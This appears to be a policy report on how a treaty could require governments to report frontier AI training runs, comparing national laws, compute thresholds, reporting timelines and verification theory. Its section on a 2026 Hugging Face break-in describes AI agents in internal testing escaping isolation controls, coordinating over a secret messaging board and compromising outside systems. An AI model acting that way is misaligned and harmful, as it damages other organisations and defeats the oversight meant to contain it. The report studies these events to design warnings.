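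Illinois has approved a similar law, SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. An auditor may well learn about training runs while checking whether a developer follows its framework, but a yearly audit would come too late to warn anyone that a run had begun.

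The states copied the threshold but not the reporting duty, apparently because the duty would have required companies to do something new. CSIS found that the bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored what companies already did. Leading developers already published safety frameworks, but they did not announce their training runs. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would also have put duties on companies that rent out computing power, the outsiders best placed to notice a large run.

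### What Washington asks for in December 2026

The US federal government currently relies on voluntary cooperation. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, told federal agencies to set up a classified benchmark for determining which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers of these models can choose to give the government access up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft set the window at 90 days, but the White House shortened it after industry complained, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026).

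A threshold based on capability can cover a dangerous model that took too little compute to reach a compute threshold. But officials can apply it only once there is a model to test, so it cannot trigger a report on a planned run. Other governments also could not adopt a classified benchmark without seeing it.

The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, also has agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release, so federal officials may know a good deal about some unreleased models. But these agreements are voluntary, and an American promise to share such information with other states would depend on the companies continuing to agree.

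In September 2026, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. They promised to monitor their models during training and deployment, to have an internal team and an outside auditor check that monitoring, and to have a board committee oversee both. According to the summary of the one-page text in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the reports go to the board. The government would learn about a training run only if the company chose to disclose it.

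President Trump then created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials led by the Director of National Intelligence and three others. It has 120 days from early October to report on AI's risks and opportunities, and it has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire their outside auditors. Congress or an agency with legal powers would have to turn the group's recommendations into duties, because the group is not a regulator.

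Several bills are before Congress. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would cover models above 10²⁶ FLOP, including computation spent on later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year. These criteria would cover a well-funded laboratory with little revenue so far, which SB 53's revenue test would miss.

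Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and there are now two stronger ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares all three. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department that could order tests of advanced models and block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before release. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside the companies and have them test models before internal use as well.

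The government would probably learn the most about training from the SAFE AI Act. The bill would let CAISI make companies set limits on the inputs to frontier development and keep to them. Compute is the most obvious input, and officials would struggle to enforce a limit on it without knowing how much each run used. Evaluators inside a company would probably also know when a large run was under way. But most of the bill's measures would start only 18 months after it became law, and Hashim and colleagues consider that delay its biggest problem.

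A reporting duty can easily miss unreleased models, as the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill on AI accidents, shows. The bill would require operators to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. It would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned their operators at least $500 million from offering them to others. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That breach began during an internal test of an unreleased model, but the bill excludes both structured tests and systems that nobody outside the company can use, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out.

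On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the law require a risk assessment before a company trains an advanced model, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. A reporting agreement would collect facts like this delay, which no American law required him to disclose.

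Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and plan to make AI rules a priority. But President Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry and prefers that companies regulate themselves, as AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports. He could veto a bill, and overriding him would take many Republican votes.

### China's rules for public services

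China's binding rules depend instead on whether a company offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. If it does, it may have to pass a security assessment and file with the authorities before launch. The Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, also require companies to train on lawfully obtained data and follow rules for labelling it. Inspectors can ask where the data came from, how much there was and how the algorithm works.

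These powers let officials examine a past run in some detail, perhaps in more detail than the Commission gets from a two-week notice. But they concern the content of the data rather than the size of the run. The Interim Measures have no compute threshold, so they cover small chatbots as well as frontier models. By the end of March 2025, regulators had registered 346 services, far more than the handful of runs an international agreement would need to cover.

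The Interim Measures also exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A company could therefore train a very large model for its own use, or for the state, without filing anything. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst, told The Indian Express that publishing a model's weights, the trained parameters that anyone can then download and run, may not clearly count as providing a service either. Developers have released several of China's most capable models this way.

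In 2026 a Chinese standards committee published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. It warns of models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments, and recommends that developers check safety during training. Zhao stresses that the framework is guidance and gives no outsider a legal right to monitor a training run in progress. Still, it shows that Chinese experts share some of American experts' concerns, which may make it easier to agree on what a report should contain.

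### When each government would hear about the same run

The main duties compare as follows.

| Measure | Trigger | Timing | Content | Recipient | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training above 10²⁵ FLOP | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold or knowing that the model will | Evidence that the model meets the threshold | European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
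| US Executive Order 14110 and proposed rule (revoked; rule never final) | Training above 10²⁶ FLOP, or a cluster above 10²⁰ FLOP per second | Every quarter, looking six months ahead | Current and planned runs, security, test results | Commerce Department | Fine or up to a year in prison |
| California SB 53 | Release, internal use or a critical incident | At release; about every three months; within 15 days or 24 hours | Model report; summary of risks; incident report | The public (model report); Office of Emergency Services (the rest) | Up to $1 million per violation |
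| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Safety incident | Within 72 hours | Incident report | Office in the state's financial regulator | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| US Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | Model passes a classified capability benchmark | Up to 30 days before release | Access to the model | Federal agencies | None |
| China's Interim Measures | Launch of a public service | Before launch, with later inspections | Security assessment and filing; training data on request | Cyberspace Administration and other regulators | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension of the service |

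Suppose a developer trains a model with 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP from January to April 2027, uses it internally over the summer and releases it worldwide in September. If the developer expects to sell the model in Europe, the Commission should hear about it by mid-January. Under the revoked American rule, the Commerce Department could have learned of the training run in October 2026. Currently, the federal government might see the model in August if the developer joins the voluntary scheme. California might receive a summary of risks from internal use in the summer and would get a report on the model in September. A Chinese developer of a similar model would file before the September launch, at least four months after training ended.

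If a developer never released a model, the European Commission, the US federal government and the Chinese government might receive no report about it. California would receive summaries of the risks from the model's internal use, but no notice of the training run. An agreement that relied on existing law would therefore be weakest for unreleased models.

### Does either side collect what a bilateral channel would need?

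The United States and China have agreed in principle to warn each other about AI incidents. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* (Project Syndicate, October 2026), Lee and Hedlin argue that a more urgent problem for the two governments is that their frontier companies do not currently provide the information those warnings would contain.

No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and bills to change this have stalled. The government also has little capacity to find out for itself. The American testing centre has a yearly budget of $15 million, while its British counterpart has almost $90 million, even though American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one. China's government, by contrast, has wide authority over companies, but several agencies share supervision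 and some lack technical skill. Many of the best experts work at private institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models.

They are right about federal law but somewhat underestimate what the United States as a whole collects. California already requires incident reports and can pass them to the federal government. Speed is the greater problem for a hotline. A warning that reaches California's government after 15 days, and the federal government later still, would be of little use to China in an emergency.

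Lee and Hedlin write about incidents and capabilities, not training runs. The American gap is wider for runs, since no state collects notices of them that it could forward, but it should also be easier to close. A company can report a run with a few figures about its chips and schedule, which it knows before it starts, whereas reporting a dangerous capability requires testing for it first, which takes skilled staff and a lot of computing power. A handful of companies could send such figures to a government office with a very small staff, though checking their accuracy would take more expertise.

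Each government therefore mainly lacks a legal instruction requiring developers to report. In the United States, this could be a short statute, with the Biden order as a draft. In China, an instruction from the Cyberspace Administration might be enough. According to Lee and Hedlin, officials from that agency and the state planning commission have visited laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models, so they may know more about planned runs than the published rules suggest. Outsiders cannot tell whether they do, and a treaty partner would probably want a published duty rather than an assurance that officials ask about runs in private.

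Lee and Hedlin want both governments to make domestic reforms now, because binding and verifiable agreements will take a long time. An AI agreement could also come first and oblige its members to pass the laws needed to carry it out, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. It would do little harm if countries without frontier developers passed these laws late.

Even a government that already collects notices would need permission to share them. The AI Act requires officials to keep what companies tell them confidential. The Commission may exchange confidential information with foreign regulators only if it has an agreement with them that guarantees adequate protection. The US Constitution forbids American states to make treaties, so their reports would have to go through the federal government.

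Existing laws also count compute differently. Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP on training and another 2 × 10²⁵ on generating artificial training data. The EU counts both, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶. California's definition mentions the original training run and later modifications but not artificial data, so the developer could claim to be below 10²⁶. Two governments acting in good faith could then disagree about whether the run was reportable.

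The European Commission currently has the clearest legal right to information about training runs, although most frontier developers are in the United States and China. Because American companies sell in Europe, the Commission may have a stronger legal claim to information about some American runs than the US government has. It has no comparable claim on a Chinese developer that stays out of the European market.

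## How could a duty to report training runs be designed?

A reporting treaty has to settle who reports, which runs count, when a report is due, what it contains, who receives it and what happens if it is late. Researchers have published answers to all of these questions, but mostly as part of plans to restrict AI. Only some of their answers would suit an agreement that just collects information.

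Four plans cover most of the options. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) is a shorter draft treaty with a similar aim. Scholefield and colleagues review such proposals and add their own, a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, in which government safety institutes audit large models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes an International AI Agency that would align national rules and monitor whether states follow them.

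| Plan | Where oversight starts | What it bans | What someone must report |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 10²² FLOP | Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP; post-training above 10²³ | Each run between 10²² and 10²⁴, before it starts |
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ FLOP | AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP | Size and location of large stocks of AI chips |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Safety institutes decide | No fixed size; states pause models that the institutes find too risky | Compute used by each cloud customer |
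| Belfield | About 10²⁶ FLOP, rising over time | No fixed size; governments halt runs that nobody announced | Planned runs; use of large data centres |

Belfield's plan comes closest to pure reporting, although he thinks that notices could eventually turn into requests for approval.

Four of the eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* set no threshold because they deal only with verification. Among the other four, MIRI's ban starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, a plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues starts at 10²⁵, and *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* both start at 10²⁷. Miotti worked on both *A Narrow Path* and the proposed 2023 treaty, whose ban starts a thousand times lower, at 10²⁴.

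A reporting duty needs a different threshold from a ban. A ban has to start below the size at which a model might become dangerous. MIRI thinks nobody knows this size, so it sets its limit far below today's frontier. A reporting duty only has to cover the runs that other governments want to know about. MIRI estimates that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs around a million dollars, so one of 10²² would cost about $10,000, which many university departments could afford. If all runs of that size had to be reported, the few that matter would be hard to pick out. A threshold of 10²⁷ might cover very few runs. Belfield's threshold of 10²⁶ suits a reporting agreement better, at least for now.

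### Who reports

The developer knows the most about a training run because it chooses the data, the schedule and the size, but it also has the clearest motive to leave something out of a report. Belfield proposes that developers notify their own government, as the revoked American rule required.

A data-centre operator can provide a second account of a training run, alongside the developer's, because it knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long. Scholefield and colleagues would therefore make cloud companies report, as well as they can, how much compute each customer uses. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) questions whether cloud companies can reliably recognise training. A developer could also divide a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP equally among three cloud companies, and each would see only 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Some leading developers own their data centres, so both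 accounts would come from the same company.

Under a treaty, governments owe each other the duty to report training runs. MIRI's treaty text requires each state to report its own runs and those of any entity within its jurisdiction. This covers military laboratories, which a duty on companies could miss. It is less clear which state must report when an American company trains a model in a Gulf state, because "jurisdiction" could refer to the company's nationality or the chips' location. It would be safer to make both states report, since each might otherwise leave the run to the other and officials might never hear of it. Giving the run a shared reference number would make it easy to delete the duplicate.

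A treaty can combine all three. Developers would report planned runs to their government, operators would separately report how much computing power their large customers used, and the government would forward the result. An office that received both sets of figures could add up the three cloud contracts in the example and ask why the developer had reported nothing.

### What triggers a report

Governments care about what a model can do, but capability cannot be measured until there is a model to test. By then it may be too late to contain a dangerous one, and *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives this as MIRI's reason for basing its threshold on compute instead. The campaign group PauseAI includes expected capability in its threshold but concedes, according to Scholefield and colleagues, that such a rule may be hard to enforce. A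 capability forecast is more useful as an item in the report itself, because a wrong forecast there would not affect whether a developer has to report.

A duty to report only new training runs would miss improvements to existing models. MIRI's proposed treaty would let people keep using models made before it took effect, including those above its limit, so it sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training, a tenth of its limit for whole runs. A reporting agreement with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP could use the same ratio and require a report for any post-training above 10²⁵ FLOP.

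Another option is to make the hardware reportable, whatever it is used for. Miotti and Wasil's treaty takes this approach, as did the Biden order's duty to report large clusters. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, that duty applied only to clusters with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second. This condition presumably helped to exclude server halls whose chips don't work together. MIRI would set a much lower threshold and forbid more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take 730 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP.

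A register of clusters shows where a large run could take place, even if the developer decides on it at the last minute, but not whether one is taking place, since the same chips can also answer users' questions. The number of entries depends heavily on the minimum size for registration. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a 2023 estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, and between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s. These counts include data centres of every kind, so the number with AI chips would be smaller.

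The minimum cluster size for the register should match the threshold for reporting runs. At 40% utilisation, a cluster needs about 16,000 H100s to perform 10²⁶ FLOP in six months. A register that started at that size would include nearly every site able to host a reportable run, without covering thousands of small ones. *A Narrow Path* goes further by limiting processing speed to 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, according to *How to Catch a GPU*. A cluster held to that speed would take almost eight years to reach the plan's other limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, again at 40% utilisation.

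Spending is easier to audit than FLOP, and California's vetoed bill SB 1047 used both. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that the bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost above $100 million, as well as versions of those models fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for more than $10 million. At MIRI's price of a million dollars per 10²⁴ FLOP, a run slightly above 10²⁶ FLOP costs just over $100 million. If the price of computing halved, the same run would cost about $50 million and would no longer be covered, although the model would be just as capable. A spending test also works badly between states, because a government laboratory may pay far more or less than the market price for its chips.

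### What counts as one run

Developers often build a model in several stages and may reuse parts of older models. Suppose a company trains two models, using 4.5 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and combines their parameters into one model. It then uses 10²⁵ FLOP to generate synthetic training data and 2 × 10²⁵ for post-training. Whether the company has to report depends on which of this compute the rule counts.

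| What the rule counts | Total FLOP | Report due at 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training of the merged model only | 2 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Pre-training of both original models | 7.5 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Pre-training and post-training | 9.5 × 10²⁵ | No |
| All of these and the synthetic data | 1.05 × 10²⁶ | Yes |

The simplest safe rule is to add up all the computation that contributed to the final model, wherever and whenever it took place. A developer would then gain nothing by pausing a run, moving it to another site or training the parts separately. Experiments whose results the developer discarded would not count. The EU already counts computation in much the same way.

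Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, give three reasons for counting only pre-training compute. Research linking compute to performance is about pre-training. Fine-tuning usually took little compute by comparison. Total compute is also impractical to keep measuring, because other companies often fine-tune the same model many times. The second reason has become weaker as developers have put more compute into post-training.

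Pistillo and Villalobos propose, as a compromise, counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They chose 15% because fine-tuning seems to improve a language model's performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, once it reaches 14.4%. But this cut-off creates a new loophole. If the reporting threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer could use 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pre-training and another 14% of that for fine-tuning, for a total of 1.03 × 10²⁶, and report nothing because only the pre-training would count.

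A relative threshold also works badly when a different company does the fine-tuning. In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If the original model took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, the company could use almost 10²⁶ FLOP without taking on those duties. A fixed threshold for post-training, like MIRI's, avoids this problem.

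Compute is harder to count when a developer uses distillation, in which a large "teacher" model helps train a smaller "student" that can perform well despite using little compute itself. The EU adds the teacher's compute to the student's (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). Pistillo and Villalobos point out that reusing a model can cut the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten, and want regulators to allow for this saving. The two methods can give different results. If a teacher uses 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and its student uses 2 × 10²⁵, adding them gives 7 × 10²⁵, which is below the threshold of 10²⁶, but multiplying the student's compute by ten to allow for the saving gives 2 × 10²⁶, which is above it.

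The multiplier depends on an uncertain estimate, especially for model expansion, in which a developer enlarges a trained model and continues training it. Pistillo and Villalobos put the compute saving at between 20% and 76%. An expanded model that took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore match an ordinary one that took between 7.5 × 10²⁵ and 2.5 × 10²⁶. They warn that the experiments behind such estimates were not designed to measure savings. Two governments could in good faith choose different figures and disagree about whether a report was due, so addition is the better rule for a treaty.

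Adding a teacher model's compute to the total for each model distilled from it could make developers report many small models. If a developer distilled 20 small models from one teacher trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, all 20 would exceed the threshold. The agreement could instead require a report only if the new work used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and have the developer list the teacher's compute separately.

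Pistillo and Villalobos would also consider the compute used to run a model. Using 100 to 1,000 times more compute on each answer than is most efficient can often make up for a hundredfold cut in training compute. A developer cannot know before training how much compute its customers will use, so this measure is of little use as a trigger for an early report. The form could still include a question about whether the developer expects to run the model with unusually large amounts of compute.

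### When the report is due

The cluster of 100,000 chips described earlier passes 10²⁵ FLOP after about 3 days and 10²⁶ FLOP after about 29 days. If the developer has two weeks to report after crossing the threshold, then the higher the threshold, the more of the run will be over by the deadline. The table compares this cluster with one ten times larger that performs the same 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Cluster | Report due, threshold 10²⁵ | Report due, threshold 10²⁶ | Run ends |
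|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips | Day 17 | Day 43 | Day 100 |
| 1,000,000 chips | Day 14 | Day 17 | Day 10 |

With the smaller cluster, other states would hear of the run when it was 17% or 43% complete, but with the larger one they would hear only after it had ended. A deadline that counts from when the threshold is crossed therefore becomes less useful as clusters grow, which is a good reason to require notice a set time before the run starts. Even under the EU's rule, a notice due two weeks after the first day of the run would come too late for the larger cluster.

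MIRI would require the report before training begins. Under the draft article on the website If Anyone Builds It, a training run is approved if the treaty's agency does not respond within 30 days, although the agency can extend this period as often as it likes. An agreement without approvals could keep the 30 days as a notice period, which would give other governments time to ask questions and let the developer start on schedule without waiting for a response.

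Early reports also have drawbacks. Plans change, so some reports will describe runs that never happen. A rival that learns of a large run a month ahead may start its own in that time. A developer that decides on a run at short notice would have to delay it or break the rule. The treaty could allow shorter notice in urgent cases, as long as the report arrived before training began, but developers in a hurry would be tempted to claim urgency even when the case wasn't urgent.

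Reports at fixed intervals are easy to organise and reveal changes made after an advance notice. Scholefield and colleagues propose that safety institutes test models at agreed points during development, and MIRI proposes that states report changes to the training procedure as developers make them. A final report gives the most accurate figures but comes too late to give warning. The best combination is probably a notice 30 days ahead, monthly updates during the run and a final report soon after it ends. The updates need only a few lines if nothing has changed.

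### What the report contains

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies promised to assess the risks of their models before and during training. They also promised to publish how they did so and to give more sensitive details to trusted bodies such as their own governments. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, works out what companies could share before a run:

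- the expected start and end dates
- the expected compute in FLOP
- a description of the training data, including any biological sequences
- the expected capabilities and risks
- how the company will monitor the model during training
- the location, owner, energy source and computing power of the cluster
- security measures
- who will test the model, with what resources and for how long

The dates would let safety institutes have testers ready when training ends. Biological data could be a sign that the model might help with work on pathogens. Belfield thinks the list would not burden companies much, because they already have all this information when they plan a run.

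Officials can also check several of the entries against one another. Suppose a developer reports a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 30,000 H100s over 60 days. At 40% utilisation, those chips could perform only about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the reported total is nearly five times too high. The developer may have made a mistake, left out a second cluster or exaggerated the run. An official could find the discrepancy with simple arithmetic and ask the developer which it was.

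For each entry, Belfield weighs the public benefit against what the company might lose. Competitors could use the dates and compute to work out when a product will appear and what it costs to build. Details of security measures could help an attacker. He is less worried about the location of the largest clusters, since anyone can see a gigawatt data centre and guess what it is for.

The recipients he has in mind are the public and a company's own government. Reporting to a rival government is harder, because it might use a cluster's location to plan sabotage and could judge from an exact FLOP figure how close the race is. MIRI would still require states to hand the agency all the training code and give its staff supervised access to the data. Inspectors might need that much to decide whether a run may proceed, but it is far more than a treaty that only requires reporting would need. Including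 the requirement in such a treaty would probably keep the United States and China from joining.

### Who receives it

Governments could send their reports directly to one another, as the United States and Russia do for missile launches. This is fast, and a government that stops sending reports can expect to stop receiving them. But every party would see everything reported, so states would probably agree to report very little.

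A secretariat could receive more detail than it passes on to the parties. The agency MIRI proposes would tell them about a declared run only if it decided that the run broke the treaty. This protects secrets well, but states would learn nothing about what their rivals were training unless the agency found a breach. Their rivals' conduct would be little more predictable than before, and that predictability might be what makes them want to join. A secretariat could solve this by sending every party a short summary of each run, giving a size range, approximate dates and the planned safety tests.

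Publishing the reports would inform people whom governments might not think to tell. Belfield mentions schools and job centres, which could prepare for a new model's effects. Publication would also let independent researchers compare the reports with satellite images and company accounts. However, companies would resist publishing their plans months ahead. A delayed yearly summary would face less opposition.

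States could start reporting training runs without a treaty, through their national safety institutes. Belfield expects the institutes to tell each other when a company plans to begin training, so that they can prepare joint tests. The network he describes did not include China in 2024, so this would not help with relations with China, which matter most.

### What happens when a report is late

The plans that restrict AI have severe remedies. Under MIRI's treaty, a state that discovers a run above the limit must report and halt it, and the run can resume only if the agency agrees. Belfield would also halt unannounced runs and might penalise both the developer and the data centre. He would back his agency with a separate agreement barring countries without certified rules from importing the most advanced chips. Miotti and Wasil's treaty has states report suspected work on highly dangerous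 AI to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto.

Automatically halting runs that were not reported on time could weaken a reporting agreement by discouraging late reports. Suppose a developer realises six weeks into a run that it should have filed a report. At MIRI's price for computing, leaving 100,000 chips idle wastes about $3.5 million a day, so a one-month halt would cost around $100 million. If the developer sees a 30% chance of being discovered, and discovery would lead to the same halt, staying silent has an expected cost of only $30 million. To make an honest late report cheaper, concealment would have to cost the developer more than about $330 million if discovered. It would be simpler to let a run continue when the developer reports it late on its own initiative.

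The response to a late report could depend on who noticed the delay. If a state corrected its own mistake, the secretariat would record the date and help it fix the procedure. If other states noticed that a report was missing, they could ask for an explanation within, say, two weeks, which is short enough for the answer to be useful during a 100-day run. A state that refused to explain, or kept missing deadlines, would stop receiving other states' reports. Requiring a state to halt a run would make sense only under a treaty that also limited runs, because otherwise the state would be punished for training that the agreement allows.

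### The Hugging Face break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how a model can cause harm before release. OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity tests on several models with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet, then compromised parts of the company's own research systems and those of Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes how the agents used a secret messaging board to coordinate the attack.

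Most of the activity in the Hugging Face breach came from an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI never intended to release the internal model, according to *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* (Underhill, 2026). A duty to report at release would therefore not have covered it.

OpenAI would have had to give notice before training if the model was above the threshold, which is plausible given its scale. The US government would then have known that a powerful model was coming, and other parties would have known that OpenAI had a large run under way. But the notice could not have warned Hugging Face, because nobody knew yet what the model would do. At most, a question about planned tests might have prompted an official to ask how OpenAI would isolate a model with its safeguards reduced.

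Updates during development would have had a better chance of warning the government in time. The behaviour that led to the breach appeared in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026). If OpenAI had been required to report each month whether a model had got around any technical control, a truthful answer in June could have alerted the government weeks before the attack. But OpenAI would first have had to recognise the problem, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. A direct question might have prompted someone at the company to look, but a company that has not noticed a problem can truthfully answer "no".

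The updates would also have to continue after training, because a duty that ended with the last training step might expire before these tests began. States could require monthly updates until the developer releases the model or stops using it.

Incident notification would have come only after OpenAI's agents had done damage in their accidental attack. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI (2026) made its first public statement on 21 July. A victim may notice an attack before the developer does, so an incident channel should accept warnings from both.

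This is a single case, and much of the evidence comes from the company involved. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent analysis but, according to Fortune, limited it to events between 7 and 13 July. Their 91-page report therefore cannot establish what OpenAI could have seen in May.

### A specimen report

The report below is for an imaginary run on the cluster of 100,000 chips. It uses the design choices that seem to work best for a treaty that doesn't limit training. The last column shows the widest group that would see each entry. The secretariat sees everything that the parties see, and the developer's own government sees the whole form.

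| Item | Entry | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | A-2027-03, advance notice, filed 29 January 2027 | All parties |
| Reporting state | State A, where both the developer and the cluster are | All parties |
| Size of run | Between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP | All parties |
| Approximate dates | First half of 2027 | All parties |
| Developer | Alder Systems, a private company | Secretariat |
| Exact dates | Pre-training from 1 March to 8 June; post-training until 30 June | Secretariat |
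| Estimated compute | Pre-training 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP; post-training 0.7 × 10²⁶; synthetic data 0.2 × 10²⁶; total 4.4 × 10²⁶, with a margin of 30% | Secretariat |
| Calculation for pre-training | 100,000 chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 40% utilisation × 8.64 million seconds | Secretariat |
| Earlier models | No merged or enlarged models; Alder's previous model (9 × 10²⁵ FLOP) generates the synthetic data | Secretariat |
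| Training data | Text, computer code and images; no biological sequences | Secretariat |
| Cluster | One data centre, about 100 megawatts; address and owner attached | Home government |
| Expected capabilities | Better than Alder's previous model at finding software flaws; may need extra safeguards under the company's own policy | Home government |
| Security | Measures against theft and sabotage attached | Home government |
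| Safety tests | At 10²⁶ FLOP (about 29 March), after pre-training and before internal use; the national safety institute has six weeks for the last round | All parties |
| Tests with reduced safeguards | Separate machines without an internet connection; staff monitor all messages between agents | Home government |
| Next reports | Monthly from 1 April until release or retirement, including any case in which the model gets around a control; at once if the run moves or its estimated size changes by more than 30%; final compute figures by 30 July | All parties see the schedule; the secretariat sees the reports |

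## How could others check a report without learning secrets?

A state might have to open its data centres to prove that it has hidden no training run, and doing so could give away its best models. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, see this kind of conflict as the main obstacle to arms control. An agreement has to reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that it helps one side attack or overtake an honest partner. Often no level of inspection meets both conditions.

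### Why states refuse inspections that could help them

Coe and Vaynman's model has two states. One of them, the builder, could arm in secret. The other, the monitor, could respond by arming too or by going to war. Both would save a great deal if the builder did not arm, and the monitor can pass some of that saving to the builder as a reward. The builder loses the reward if the monitor catches it arming, so it keeps its promise as long as

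d × [λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ d × λ × G − k.

The left side is the reward the builder can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. S is the largest reward the monitor can offer, G is how much better off the builder is if it finishes arming than if it is caught, and k is the cost of trying for one period. λ is the chance of finishing within a period, and τ is the chance that the monitor notices an unfinished attempt. d is the weight on the next period, as in the earlier game.

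Suppose lasting peace is worth 10 to the two states together, while conflict is worth 5 to the monitor and 2 to the builder. The largest reward is then 10 − 5 − 2 = 3. If the builder could secure 7 once it had armed, G is 7 − 2 = 5. The monitor has to watch more closely when the builder can arm faster. With d at 0.9 and k at 0.3, it has to notice 26% of unfinished attempts if λ is 0.4, but 72% if λ is 0.6.

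The two states can agree without inspections if the monitoring state can see enough from outside, using satellites and spies. Otherwise, the other state can let inspectors in. As long as the inspectors learn nothing else of military value, some level of imperfect inspection will always make an agreement possible.

But inspectors usually do learn something else, such as how well a base is defended. In the example with λ at 0.6, peace from the next period onwards is worth 9 today. The builder could shut out the inspectors and arm openly, which is worth 0.9 × (0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 2) − 0.3 = 4.2, so it won't accept less than that. This leaves 4.8 for the monitor. If inspections raise the value of conflict to the monitor by more than about 7%, from 5 to above 5.3, the monitor would rather fight than keep the agreement. The builder foresees this and refuses inspections, so agreement is impossible.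 Coe and Vaynman get similar results when both states can arm, as both could with AI.

Coe and Vaynman test their argument on three periods. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared that the United States would use them to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the world, which contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them. The powers did limit large warships, which Coe and Vaynman think spies could check reliably. That seems too optimistic, since Downs and colleagues found that the United States missed most of Japan's naval violations. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

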